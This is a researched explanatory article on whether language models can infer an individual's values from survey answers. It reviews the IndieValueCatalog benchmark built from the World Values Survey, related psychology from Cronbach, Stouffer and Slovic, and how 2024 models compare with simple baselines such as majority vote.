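# Can language models reason about one person's values and preferences, and how should this be tested?

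## What does it mean to reason about one person's values?

Reasoning about one person's values means working out what that person cares about from evidence about them, then using that to predict what they will say or choose. Researchers now give this task to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of their tests start from surveys that real people have answered.

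In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues give a model 50 to 200 first-person statements. Each represents an answer the same real person gave to the World Values Survey (WVS), a large international survey of social, political, religious and moral attitudes. One statement might be "I don't believe in life after death". The model then receives 39 other questions from the survey and, for each one, has to pick the statement that matches the person's answer.

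The answers the model is given are *demonstrations*, and the questions whose answers are hidden are *probe questions*. Some probe questions are closely related to a demonstration. For example, someone who rejects life after death probably doesn't believe in hell either. Others are only distantly related, since a person's view of the afterlife doesn't settle whether they put freedom above equality or how much they trust strangers. To predict those answers, a model needs a general picture of the person, or at least a good knowledge of which opinions tend to go together.

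### Values and preferences

A *value* is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as honesty, tradition or security. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) lists six features of values, two of which bear on prediction. The first is that values apply across situations, whereas an attitude concerns a specific action or object. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. The second is that people rank their values, so a decision usually involves a trade-off. Schwartz's example is going to church, which may serve tradition and conformity but work against pleasure and independence. Two people who care about all four can make different choices about going because they rank them differently.

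A *preference*, which is narrower than a value, is a person's ranking of particular options, such as one chatbot answer over another. Values help to explain preferences, but inferring a value from a preference is risky. Schwartz gives the example of a survey question about which goal a country should put first. Someone who picks "protecting freedom of speech" is presumably tolerant and open to ideas, but an intolerant member of a fringe group might also pick it out of fear of the government. Inferring values from opinions therefore requires many questions, across many areas of life, and a search for consistency that may not be there. A model faces much the same problem when it has to infer a person's values from 200 demonstrations in its prompt.

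*Individualistic values* are the values of one particular person. Jiang and colleagues note in a footnote that the phrase does not refer to valuing individualism. Everyone has individualistic values in this sense, including a woman who puts obedience and her parents' wishes above everything else. Some researchers study individualism itself. For example, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares how individualist or collectivist the answers of three models are with what people in the same countries report in the WVS.

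### Three tasks that use the same questions

That comparison is about the models and doesn't involve any particular person. Studies of language models and values have at least three different aims, often pursued with the same survey questions, and a result about one can be mistaken for a result about another.

The simplest aim is to find out what values a model expresses when it hasn't been told whose views to represent. The researcher asks a question and records the answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) treats the reply to the plain English question as the model's own "opinion" and measures how much the reply changes when the prompt mentions a country. The quotation marks are appropriate because researchers observe only a tendency to answer one way.

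A researcher may instead want the model to match the spread of opinion in a group. If half the people in a country put freedom first and half put equality first, the model should give each answer half the time. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the target as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is a question, y an answer and g a group. The probability that the model gives answer y should be close to the probability that people in the group give it.

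In the opening case, the model must predict how one person answered: for person *i* and probe question *q*, it must pick the answer that *i* gave to *q*. Survey respondents are anonymous, but each answer came from a particular person, so the prediction is right or wrong about that person.

A model's success at matching a group is weak evidence that it can match the group's members. If fifty of a hundred people put freedom above equality, a model that answers "equality" for those fifty and "freedom" for the rest matches the spread perfectly but misjudges every person. A model can also miss the spread while being right about most people. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) catalogues a file in which 1,380 of 2,596 United States respondents said they felt "quite secure". A model that gave this answer for everybody would be right about more than half of them, but it would miss the spread completely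 because it would predict that nobody felt unsafe.

Average scores can hide the same problem. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment by Stereotyping* that a model's answers can correlate well with people's answers because the model predicts the typical answer for each person's demographic group, without distinguishing between individuals in that group.

### Pluralistic and individualistic alignment

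Interest in modeling individual people's values grew out of a criticism of how developers train chatbots. *Alignment* means making an AI system act according to human intentions and values. A standard method is to have people judge a model's answers and train the model towards the answers they prefer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that this method fits the model to an "average" preference and treats the differences between people as noise. They call for *pluralistic alignment*, which means making AI serve people who disagree.

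They describe three ways a model could be pluralistic, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An *Overton-pluralistic* model sets out the range of reasonable positions (the "Overton window" is the range of opinion that a public finds acceptable at a given time). A *steerable* model takes a stated perspective, such as that access for people with limited mobility comes first, and answers faithfully from it. A *distributional* model gives each position about as often as the population does.

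Jiang and colleagues apply the idea to individuals and call the result *individualistic alignment*. They argue that most work on pluralism begins by sorting people into groups that researchers fix in advance, by country, age, personality or culture. This hides differences within a group, and a model that relies on the group label may stereotype. Two Egyptian women of forty with the same schooling can disagree about divorce, God and whether having children is a duty. A model that knows only their country, age, sex and education cannot tell them apart. If it starts from each woman's own statements, nobody has to decide beforehand which categories matter. Predicting a person's other answers is only a first step, because, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, even a good model of someone's values would leave open how a system should act on it.

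Researchers disagree about whether this still counts as pluralistic alignment. Jiang and colleagues call it the "maximal version". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, classifies personalization as the steerable kind, since the model adopts one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate topic, because getting one user right doesn't show that a system represents the disagreement in a population. Wu and Bodhwani seem right about what the evidence can establish. A model that predicted every member of a population correctly would also reproduce the spread of views. But if a model makes some errors, they can all fall on the people who hold the rarer view, as they do when it answers "quite secure" for everyone.

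### Where the answers come from

The World Values Survey (WVS) has run in successive waves since 1981, in over 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. Its eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned into 2026. One item in the seventh-wave questionnaire reads "Could you tell me how secure do you feel these days?" and offers four answers, from "very secure" to "not at all secure". Jiang and colleagues turn such answers into sentences like "I feel very secure these days" for their dataset, IndieValueCatalog. By Schwartz's definition, that sentence reports a feeling, not a value, so a test built from a survey can use the word "value" loosely.

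The General Social Survey (GSS) covers only the United States. *About the GSS*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, describes a nationally representative survey of adults that has run since 1972, with questions on topics including civil liberties, crime, morality and national spending. One GSS question is whether people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful in dealing with them. Both surveys are useful for testing individual prediction because they put many questions to the same person, so a researcher can show a model some of the answers and hold back the rest.

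*Schwartz values* come from a psychological theory with accompanying questionnaires. The original 1992 version has ten values arranged in a circle, in which neighbouring values support each other and opposite values conflict.

| Value | What it aims at | Part of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
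| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking social rules | Conservation |
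| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) notes that people do pursue opposing values, but through different acts and at different times.

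Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. One reason was a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that measured two kinds of security separately and found a difference that a single score would have hidden. Concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for one's own safety did not.

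An older Schwartz questionnaire asks how important an item such as "social justice (correcting injustice, care for the weak)" is as a guiding principle in the respondent's life. The questionnaire for the 19 values has 57 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, average the ratings for each value and subtract the respondent's overall average. Somebody who averages 5 overall and gives tradition 4.5 therefore scores below zero on tradition, while somebody who averages 3 and gives it 4 scores above zero. The resulting *value profile* summarizes which values a person puts ahead of others.

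### Demographics and changes of mind

Collecting 200 answers from a user takes a lot of effort. An easier way to guess at someone's values is *demographic prompting*, which means telling the model only the person's age, sex, country, education and similar facts, then asking how that person would answer. Zhong and colleagues, for example, put a short profile before each WVS question, with entries such as "age: 45, education: Bachelor's, SES: middle class" (SES is socioeconomic status). Such facts narrow the guess but don't determine the answer. In the American WVS file, 311 people felt very secure and 800 felt not very secure, even though they had the same nationality.

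The person's own answer can also change. *Retest agreement* is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again, usually some weeks later. Suppose a respondent says "quite secure" in March and "not very secure" in April. A model that predicted "quite secure" was right in March and wrong in April, although the model did not change. The respondent may have answered carelessly once, or there may have been a burglary in between. Either way, a test that scores a model against a single round of answers counts the difference as the model's mistake.

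### What the ability is for

Giving advice is the clearest use for reasoning about one person's values. Someone with a job offer abroad and an ailing father at home may ask a chatbot what to do, and there is no correct answer to look up. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that a helpful reply in such cases depends on who is asking, and that one policy for all users can't provide it. They prefer to base the reply on the person's values rather than on records of past behaviour, because people who want advice keep bringing new situations, and values are supposed to apply across situations.

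Reasoning about one person's values matters a little more when an assistant acts for a user. A program that books travel or answers mail for someone makes many small decisions, such as whether a cheaper flight is worth missing a family dinner. It can ask the user about a few of these, but it has to guess the rest without the user seeing them, and a guess that suits most people may not suit that user.

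Researchers also want models to stand in for survey respondents. Sorensen and colleagues mention testing a survey on a model before giving it to people, and simulating whole populations. If a study needs only the percentage of people who would agree with a statement, a model that matches the distribution of answers is enough. Studying how one person's opinions relate to each other requires more, because a model could get every percentage right and still combine opinions in ways no real person does.

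These uses put the person into the prompt in different ways. Wedgwood and colleagues call it *personalization* when the model adapts to the user it is talking to, a *persona* when the model answers as if it were the person, and *forecasting* when it predicts the person's answer from outside. Their example is the question of whether a 20-year-old woman in the United States is old enough to drive. The answer should be the same whether she asks the model herself, the model answers as her, or someone else asks about her. On a question about values, the three answers may differ, and it isn't clear that they should match, since a user who mentions her country may not want an answer tailored to it. So a model that forecasts a person's survey answers well might still advise that person badly.

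Jiang and colleagues see a danger in a system being able to reason about one person's values. The system needs private information to learn those values, and whoever runs it could use what it has learned to influence that person's political views.

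## What would show that a model understands a person and not a typical respondent?

Imagine two towns, Ashby and Barton, with 100 adults each. A survey asks everyone whether religion is important in their life and whether the government should do more for the poor. In both towns, 50 people say yes to each question. The towns differ only in how many people say yes to both.

| Religion important? | Do more for the poor? | People in Ashby | People in Barton |
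|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 50 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 50 |
| No | No | 50 | 0 |

In Ashby only the religious people want more done for the poor, and in Barton only the non-religious people do. A model given only the totals for each question can't tell the towns apart or predict a person's answers better than chance. Whether it answers yes for everyone or guesses at random, it will on average be right for 50 of every 100 people on each question.

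Now suppose the model learns how the answers combine in Barton, and a woman from Barton says that religion is important to her. The model can then predict with certainty that she doesn't want the government to do more. If it knows the Barton pattern but not her answer, or her answer but not her town, it has only an even chance of being right.

Real opinions don't line up so neatly. If Ashby had 40 people in each of the two matching rows and 10 in each of the mixed ones, the totals would still be 50/50, and the same reasoning would be right about 80 people and wrong about the 20 who break the pattern. To get those 20 right, the model would have to learn something else about them.

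### Six claims, from weak to strong

The claim that a model "understands" people's values could mean any of the following, ordered by how specific each is to an individual.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model matches a population's answers | Its answers are as frequent as those of a proper sample, including the rare ones |
| It matches a subgroup's answers | The same, measured against people in that subgroup |
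| It predicts one person better than any group fact does | It tells apart people who share all the same group facts |
| It carries what it learned to a new domain | It predicts answers about an area of life on which it has seen nothing from that person |
| It changes its prediction for the right reason | New evidence shifts the predictions it bears on and leaves the others alone |
| It knows when it cannot tell | Its confidence drops when the evidence is poor |

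A model can still satisfy a later claim and fail an earlier one.

Showing that a model matches even a population takes more than one number. Suppose 70% of people choose one answer, 20% another and 10% a third, while a model gives the three answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani use these figures to show the weakness of a common measure, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between two sets of shares. The distance here is only 0.1, even though the model never gives an answer that 10% of people choose.

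A model can also match the population perfectly while making large errors about the groups in it. In another of their examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose option A, so half of the population chooses it. A model that swaps the two percentages also predicts half.

Researchers often tell a model which group to represent and check that its answers change. But the change may overshoot. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare the model with the group's real answers before and after the instruction:

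Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_g, P_H)

P_H is the group's answers, P₀ is the model's answers without the group label, P_g is its answers with the label, and D is the distance between two sets of answers. If 60% of a group answer yes, and the model answers yes 50% of the time without the label and 90% with it, the label moves the model's answers in the right direction but increases its error from 0.1 to 0.3. Δ, the error without the label minus the error with it, is then −0.2. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, since a model that relies on stereotypes will tend to produce a false difference.

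### Telling people apart

Psychologists ran into the problem of separating a person from a type in the 1950s. Researchers then measured how well a judge understood somebody by asking the judge to fill in a questionnaire the way that person had. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed that the resulting score mixes several abilities. On a rating scale, person *o*'s answer to item *i* can be written as

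x_oi = m + p_o + q_i + r_oi

where m is the average of all answers, p_o is how far this person's answers generally run above or below it, q_i is how far answers to this item run above or below it, and r_oi is whatever remains. A judge can go wrong on each part separately. Someone who gets the q's right has what Cronbach calls *stereotype accuracy*, which means knowing which statements people in general agree with. Getting the r's right is *differential accuracy*: seeing that this man agrees with this statement more than his own habits and everyone else's answers would suggest.

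Knowing what is normal can easily be mistaken for insight. Cronbach cites a study by Lorge and Diamond in which people estimated how many test-takers would pass each item of an ability test. The best judges' estimates correlated 0.73 with the true order of difficulty, and the worst judges' 0.56. After Lorge and Diamond told them how hard a few of the items were, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.73, which removed most of the gap between good and bad judges.

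Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people usually think, so a model could score respectably just by predicting the typical answers of a person's group. Evidence that it understands the individual has to come from people whom group facts can't distinguish, such as two Egyptian women of the same age and schooling. If the researcher swaps the two women's demonstrations, the model's predictions should swap too. The predictions based on each woman's demonstrations should also match her own hidden answers better than the other woman's.

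Applying this knowledge to a new domain is harder. For example, the model would have to predict a person's view on income differences without having seen anything from them about economics. Jiang and colleagues spread their probe questions over 13 subject categories and draw the demonstrations from the rest of the survey, so a model predicting a person's answer on religion will usually have seen that person's other answers on religion. A test of transfer would withhold all of the person's answers on the subject being tested.

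### Changing its mind, and knowing its limits

Suppose a man says that he goes to church every week, and a model predicts that he believes in hell and disapproves of divorce. He then adds that he goes only because his mother can't get there alone. A model that understands him should now assign a lower probability to both predictions and a higher probability that he feels a duty to his parents. Its prediction about, say, his trust in the police should hardly change.

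Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, come close to testing whether a model understands a person and not a typical respondent. They trained a model to predict a person's ratings from a short written description of that person's values. For each question, they took the two descriptions, out of 100, that led to the most different predictions, and had another model, Gemini, match each prediction to its description. One question was whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine. The model gave a 92% probability to "moral" with one description and 94% to "immoral" with the other. One description stressed the collective good and the other individual liberty, which made the match easy. Across six datasets, Gemini matched 80% to 96% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

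So the model's predictions follow the meaning of the description, at least when two descriptions imply very different answers. This result is weaker evidence about people, because the researchers swapped one description for another and nobody in the experiment said anything new about themselves. A prediction can follow from a description that is wrong about the person.

Knowing when it can't tell is, oddly, the ability for which there is an exact rule. Cronbach worked out how strongly a judge should distinguish between people. If the judge's average is right, the mean squared error is

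s_y² + s_x² − 2·r·s_y·s_x

where s_x is the true spread (standard deviation) of people's scores, s_y is the spread of the judge's guesses, and r is the correlation between guesses and truth. The error is smallest when s_y = r·s_x. Take a teacher who guesses the IQs of a class in which the true spread is 16, and whose guesses correlate 0.5 with the truth. The best spread for the guesses is 8, which gives an error of 192. If the teacher spreads the guesses over the full 16, the error is 256, exactly what it would be if the teacher had guessed the class average for every child. Cronbach concludes that a judge with poor evidence should treat people as if they were nearly alike.

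A model that infers a full set of conservative views from one remark about church may be right more often than chance, but less often than if it had predicted the average response.

For models that give probabilities, researchers check *calibration*, which means that predictions made with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues found that their trained models were well calibrated. Calibration is necessary but proves little on its own. A model that gave every resident of Ashby a 50% chance of wanting more done for the poor would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one resident from another. The model's confidence also has to rise when it is given useful information about a person.

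### A lookup also predicts

One objection is that none of this requires understanding. A program could find the survey respondents most like the person in question and copy their answers without understanding what the answers mean. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, this kind of lookup did better than GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

A high accuracy score is therefore no proof of understanding.

 

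A lookup stops working, however, once the evidence becomes detailed. Stouffer (1941), in *Notes on the Case-Study and the Unique Case*, describes a man called Smith whom an investigator has rated on ten traits at two points in his life, with four categories for each trait. There are over a trillion possible combinations of ratings, so no sample is likely to contain a second Smith. A statistician can merge categories until other people match him, but merging discards facts about Smith, so the statistician has to decide which ones matter, and that is much of what people mean by understanding someone.

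A lookup of survey answers would keep matching the man who takes his mother to church with devout churchgoers, because no survey records his explanation for going. A model that revised the right predictions when given that explanation would have done something the lookup can't.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. This person may like apples more, but the record would fit equally well if they cared only about making exactly that sequence of purchases. Sorensen and colleagues likewise acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and that their system may pick one arbitrarily. New situations can rule out some of these explanations, but probably never all of them. A model can therefore predict someone correctly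 and be wrong about their reasons. This does little harm in a survey, but it could do a lot when the model gives advice, because what it should recommend next depends on those reasons.

### Borrowing from other people

Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether knowledge of people in general tells them about anyone in particular. At the end of the 19th century, the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband proposed the terms *nomothetic* for research that looks for general laws and *idiographic* for research that studies the particular case, according to *The Person as a Focus for Research* (Lundh, 2015). In *The Psychologist's Frame of Reference*, Allport (1940) reported from a reading of more than 1,600 articles, published in fourteen journals between 1888 and 1938, that studies of single cases had once been fairly popular but the field had nearly abandoned them. According to *The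 Psychologist*, a British Psychological Society magazine, Allport hoped that the two approaches would coexist, but psychologists came to treat them as rivals.

Peter Molenaar renewed the argument for studying individuals in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). *When Average Isn't Good Enough* credits him with connecting this argument to *ergodicity*, a concept from physics. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one person over time gives the same statistics as measuring many people at once. A finding about the group carries over to each member only if the process is ergodic.

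People often don't meet this condition. *Person, Population, Mechanism* (2023) describes a study by Fisher and colleagues that used six samples and found up to four times as much variation within individuals as in the groups. Across people, more fear always went with more avoidance. Within some individuals, though, there was no such link, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* reports that people with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but when researchers followed 30 individuals, the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from one person to the next.

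These findings undermine predictions about how a person will change, but not the Barton prediction, which uses a difference between people to tell residents apart at a single time. If a woman in Barton became religious next year, we couldn't conclude from the survey that she would turn against spending on the poor. A model trained on one round of answers has learned how people differ, but it may have learned very little about how any of them changes.

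Stouffer argues that even a prediction based only on one person's history depends on a generalization about people. An investigator who predicts that Smith will succeed because he always has is assuming that people who have succeeded before tend to succeed again. The investigator's confidence also rests on other cases. If 40 of 50 equally confident forecasts came true, the best estimate is that this one has an 80% chance of coming true. On this argument, nobody has purely individual knowledge of Smith, and it makes little sense to ask a model for it.

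Stouffer is right about that, but a model that understands a person can still draw on knowledge of other people, as long as evidence about that person also affects its conclusions. Stouffer himself notes that a prisoner's record of reoffending is among the best predictors of how parole will go, and that life insurers add a medical examination to their tables. Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues distinguish whom psychologists want to draw conclusions about from how they do the research, two matters that psychologists have tended to confuse. Researchers can therefore use data about thousands of people to help draw a conclusion about one person.

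Credit for a prediction can't be divided between the town's pattern and the person's own answer. In Barton, the pattern alone gives even odds, the woman's answer alone gives even odds, and together they give certainty, so it would be meaningless to say that 60% of the prediction came from the town and 40% from her. A researcher can still remove her answer, or replace it with a neighbour's, and measure how much worse the prediction gets.

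### Preferences made by the question

The most troubling objection comes from experiments on choice. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews research he began with Sarah Lichtenstein. In one of their studies, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and about half of the gamblers chose each. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

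People often choose the bet with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the larger payoff. Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, and pricing to the amount. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit this result by testing a list of possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Similar reversals occur in matters closer to values. When Irwin and colleagues asked people to choose between cleaner air and a better computer, people tended to choose the air but put a higher price on the computer; 41% of participants reversed in this way. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering. In those cases, a model would have no existing preference to predict.

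This conclusion has limits. Slovic applies it to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and he reports that two teams eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who has prayed daily for forty years is unlikely to construct a view of religion when the interviewer asks. The reversals are also regular, so a model that knew the form of the question could have predicted most of the casino answers, but it would have been predicting how gamblers in general respond to prices.

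Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to their earlier levels within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. This suggests that people have a baseline that a model could try to predict, even if the answers they give in the middle of a decision depart from it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people construct preferences, ask what they construct them from, and propose a three-step model of decisions. A person *evaluates* the options separately by each value that applies, *commensurates* by weighing those values against each other in the situation at hand, and then *decides*. Their example is someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may care steadily about both freedom and security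 yet answer differently on different days, because the weighing is unsettled. Perhaps neither option is better and they aren't equally good either. If so, a model should predict that the person has no settled ranking, and a forced-choice test will mark that prediction wrong.

This is the best reply to the objection because it identifies what could stay fixed while the answers change. But it is still a proposal about how people decide, and the casino results don't show that the underlying values are steadier than the preferences. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) suggests the more cautious aim of matching the range of answers a person might give, with the right probability for each. Checking this would mean asking the same person the same question several times and in several wordings, which goes beyond retest agreement, where the wording stays the same.

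A further difficulty is that a chatbot may change the preferences it is trying to predict. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems, so a system fitted to one snapshot of a user may misrepresent the user's longer-term commitments. If a chatbot predicts that a user will take the job abroad, spends an hour discussing it with them and turns out to be right, it may have understood the user or persuaded them to go. Telling which would require a record of what the user wanted before the conversation.

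## How does IndieValueCatalog test individual value reasoning?

Jiang and colleagues built IndieValueCatalog from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Interviewers collected the answers between 2017 and 2022, before the tested models came out, so those models could not have influenced them. Other researchers had already used the survey to compare models with countries and other groups, but Jiang and colleagues say their test was the first to use it for predicting individual respondents. They released the work in October 2024 and published it in July 2025 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting.

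### From survey questions to statements

WVS questions come in several formats, including lists of options, agreement scales and ratings from 1 to 10. Jiang and colleagues rewrote every possible answer to 253 questions as a first-person sentence, in two versions. The *refined* version keeps degrees of opinion, while the *polar* version mostly keeps only which side a person is on.

The question about feeling secure has four possible answers, and each becomes a refined statement. The polar version has only two statements, one for people who answered "very secure" or "quite secure" and one for everybody else. If someone answered "quite secure", the refined test requires a model to pick that answer out of four, while the polar test only requires it to recognize that the person feels secure.

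Longer scales lose more detail when converted into statements. Respondents rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10, and the refined version merges those ten points into four statements, covering 1–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–10. The polar version divides the scale between 5 and 6, so a person who answered 5 and a person who answered 6 end up on opposite sides.

The polar version is much easier, even for a program that uses no information about the respondents. Among the American respondents, a program that always picked "quite secure" would be right for 53% of people in the refined test, while one that always picked the secure side would be right for 65% in the polar test. A score of 60% on this question would therefore be fairly good in the refined test but poor in the polar test.

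Jiang and colleagues turned the 253 questions into 929 refined statements (3.7 per question) and 567 polar ones (2.2 per question, because some questions don't reduce to two sides). They also turned 31 demographic questions into statements such as "I'm an immigrant to this country", which they show to the model only in some versions of the test. The dataset covers 93,279 people, who answered 242 of the 253 questions on average. Of these people, 15,819 answered all 253.

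The IndieValueCatalog paper calculates that a person could answer the polar questions in about 4 × 10⁸⁶ different ways, and takes this as a sign of how hard it is to predict anyone's exact choices. The number makes the task look harder than it is, because people's opinions are correlated. Very few people, for example, pray daily and also firmly deny that God exists. The test also scores each answer separately, so a model can get credit without predicting all of a person's answers correctly.

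### What the model has to do

Jiang and colleagues set aside 800 people for testing, sampled to balance demographic groups, and kept the rest for training. They use 39 questions as probes and draw the demonstrations from the other 214.

The prompt tells the model to learn about the person's general values from the demonstrations and then to select, for each probe question, the statement the person would most likely agree with. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. They used only one prompt wording to save computing costs, so their scores don't show how much a different wording would have changed the results.

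A model might do well or badly because of the particular 39 questions. To guard against this, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with three sets of probes and averaged the results. Two of the sets share nine questions, so the safeguard is a little weaker than it looks. Each model makes 117 predictions about each person, or 93,600 in all. Its accuracy for person *i* is

Acc_i = (1/117) · Σ_j Σ_q 1[ŝ_iq = s_iq]

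where *j* runs over the three sets, *q* runs over the 39 questions in each set, s_iq is the statement that matches the person's real answer and ŝ_iq is the model's choice. The bracket counts as 1 if the two are the same and 0 if they aren't. If a model gets 74 of the 117 right for somebody, its accuracy for that person is 63.2%. The model's overall score is the average over the 800 people.

This formula gives no credit for coming close. If a man feels very secure, a model that picks "quite secure" in the refined test scores zero, the same as a model that picks "not at all secure". *ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) built a separate test from the WVS and reported both accuracy and *mean absolute error*, which is the average distance between the predicted and real answers on questions whose answers have an order. On the security question, the first model would be off by one step and the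 second by three.

### The Value Inequity Index

An average over 800 people can hide the fact that a model predicts some groups much better than others. Jiang and colleagues measure this with the *Value Inequity Index*. They divide the 800 people along a demographic dimension, such as income, and compute the model's accuracy for each group. They take the standard deviation of those accuracies, repeat this for the other dimensions and average the results:

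σ_INEQUITY = (1/|D|) · Σ_k SD(Acc of each group in dimension k)

where |D| is the number of dimensions. They give this number as 13, although one of their tables averages over 16.

For example, a hypothetical model might have an accuracy of 60% for people with low incomes, 64% for those with middle incomes and 68% for those with high incomes. The mean is 64, and the squared differences from it average (16 + 0 + 16) / 3, or 10.67, so the standard deviation is 3.27. If the model's accuracy is 63% for women and 65% for men, the standard deviation is 1. With only these two dimensions, the index is the average of the two standard deviations, (3.27 + 1) / 2, or about 2.1 percentage points.

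Of the ten models Jiang and colleagues compared, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest index, at 1.94, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had the highest, at 3.24. Llama-3.1-70B and the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had the same accuracy, 63.7%, but GPT-4o's index was much higher, at 2.87.

The index has to be read together with accuracy, so Jiang and colleagues are only partly right to read a lower index as more impartial. A program that picks statements at random would have an index close to zero because its expected accuracy is the same for everyone, but it would not be a fair judge of people's values.

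A high index doesn't prove partiality either, because some groups are easier to predict by any method. If 90% of one group and 55% of another feel secure, a program that always predicts "secure" is right 90% of the time for the first group and 55% for the second. That gap comes from how much the members of each group agree, and a model could show the same gap even if it had learned as much about the second group as the first. Comparing each model's gaps with a simple program's gaps on the same groups would separate this effect from partiality.

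### What the models of 2024 scored

The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-72B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and two sizes of Mixtral. With 200 demonstrations, they scored between 55% and 65% on average on the polar questions, compared with 45% for random picking.

Jiang and colleagues examined GPT-4o most closely by varying what it saw about each person.

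| What GPT-4o saw | Polar accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| Demographic facts only | 60.3% |
| 50 statements | 60.6% |
| 200 statements | 63.5% |

The first 50 statements added roughly seven correct answers out of 117, and the next 150 added only three or four more. This is unsurprising, since a person's later opinions often repeat what the first 50 already implied.

Demographic facts alone gave about the same accuracy as 50 statements. Adding them when GPT-4o already had the statements raised its accuracy slightly, but not statistically significantly. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the statements already contain what the demographic facts would add. The same facts significantly improved the accuracy of the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this model had trouble interpreting the statements.

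The result was different on the refined questions, where GPT-4o scored 33.1% with no information about the person, 35.6% with 200 statements, and 40.7% with demographic facts alone. A few facts such as age and income thus helped the model more than 200 of the person's own opinions, which fits badly with the paper's conclusion that demographics can't stand in for an individual's values. One possible reason is that the statements helped GPT-4o predict which side of a question the person was on, but not how strongly they held that view. Mean absolute error would have helped to check this.

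Models did better on happiness and well-being and on ethical norms than on economic values and the *postmaterialist index*, a set of questions about which goals a country should put first. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that answers were harder to predict on subjects where people disagreed more. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict the answers of 480 WVS respondents, and measured the *entropy* of the answers in each subject and country, which is higher when people spread more evenly over the options. Accuracy fell as entropy rose, with a correlation of −0.58. For example, a stranger's view of theft is easy to predict because most people in most countries condemn it, while people disagree far more about whether incomes should be more equal. This is a simpler explanation for the difference between subjects than that models understand ethics better than economics.

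### Majority vote and similar respondents

A score of 63% is less impressive when compared with the results of simpler methods. Jiang and colleagues tested several that use no language model. One of these, the *majority baseline*, predicts that everyone will give the most common answer among the training respondents. It pools respondents from all countries, so an Egyptian and a New Zealander get the same prediction.

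Other programs look up other respondents' answers. One kind copies the answer of the training respondent who shares the most demonstrations with the person, and another gives the majority answer in a cluster of the most similar respondents.

| Method | Polar | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.37% | 27.87% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.79% | 33.06% |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts only | 60.31% | 40.69% |
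| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.46% | 35.59% |
| Majority baseline | 64.95% | 48.70% |
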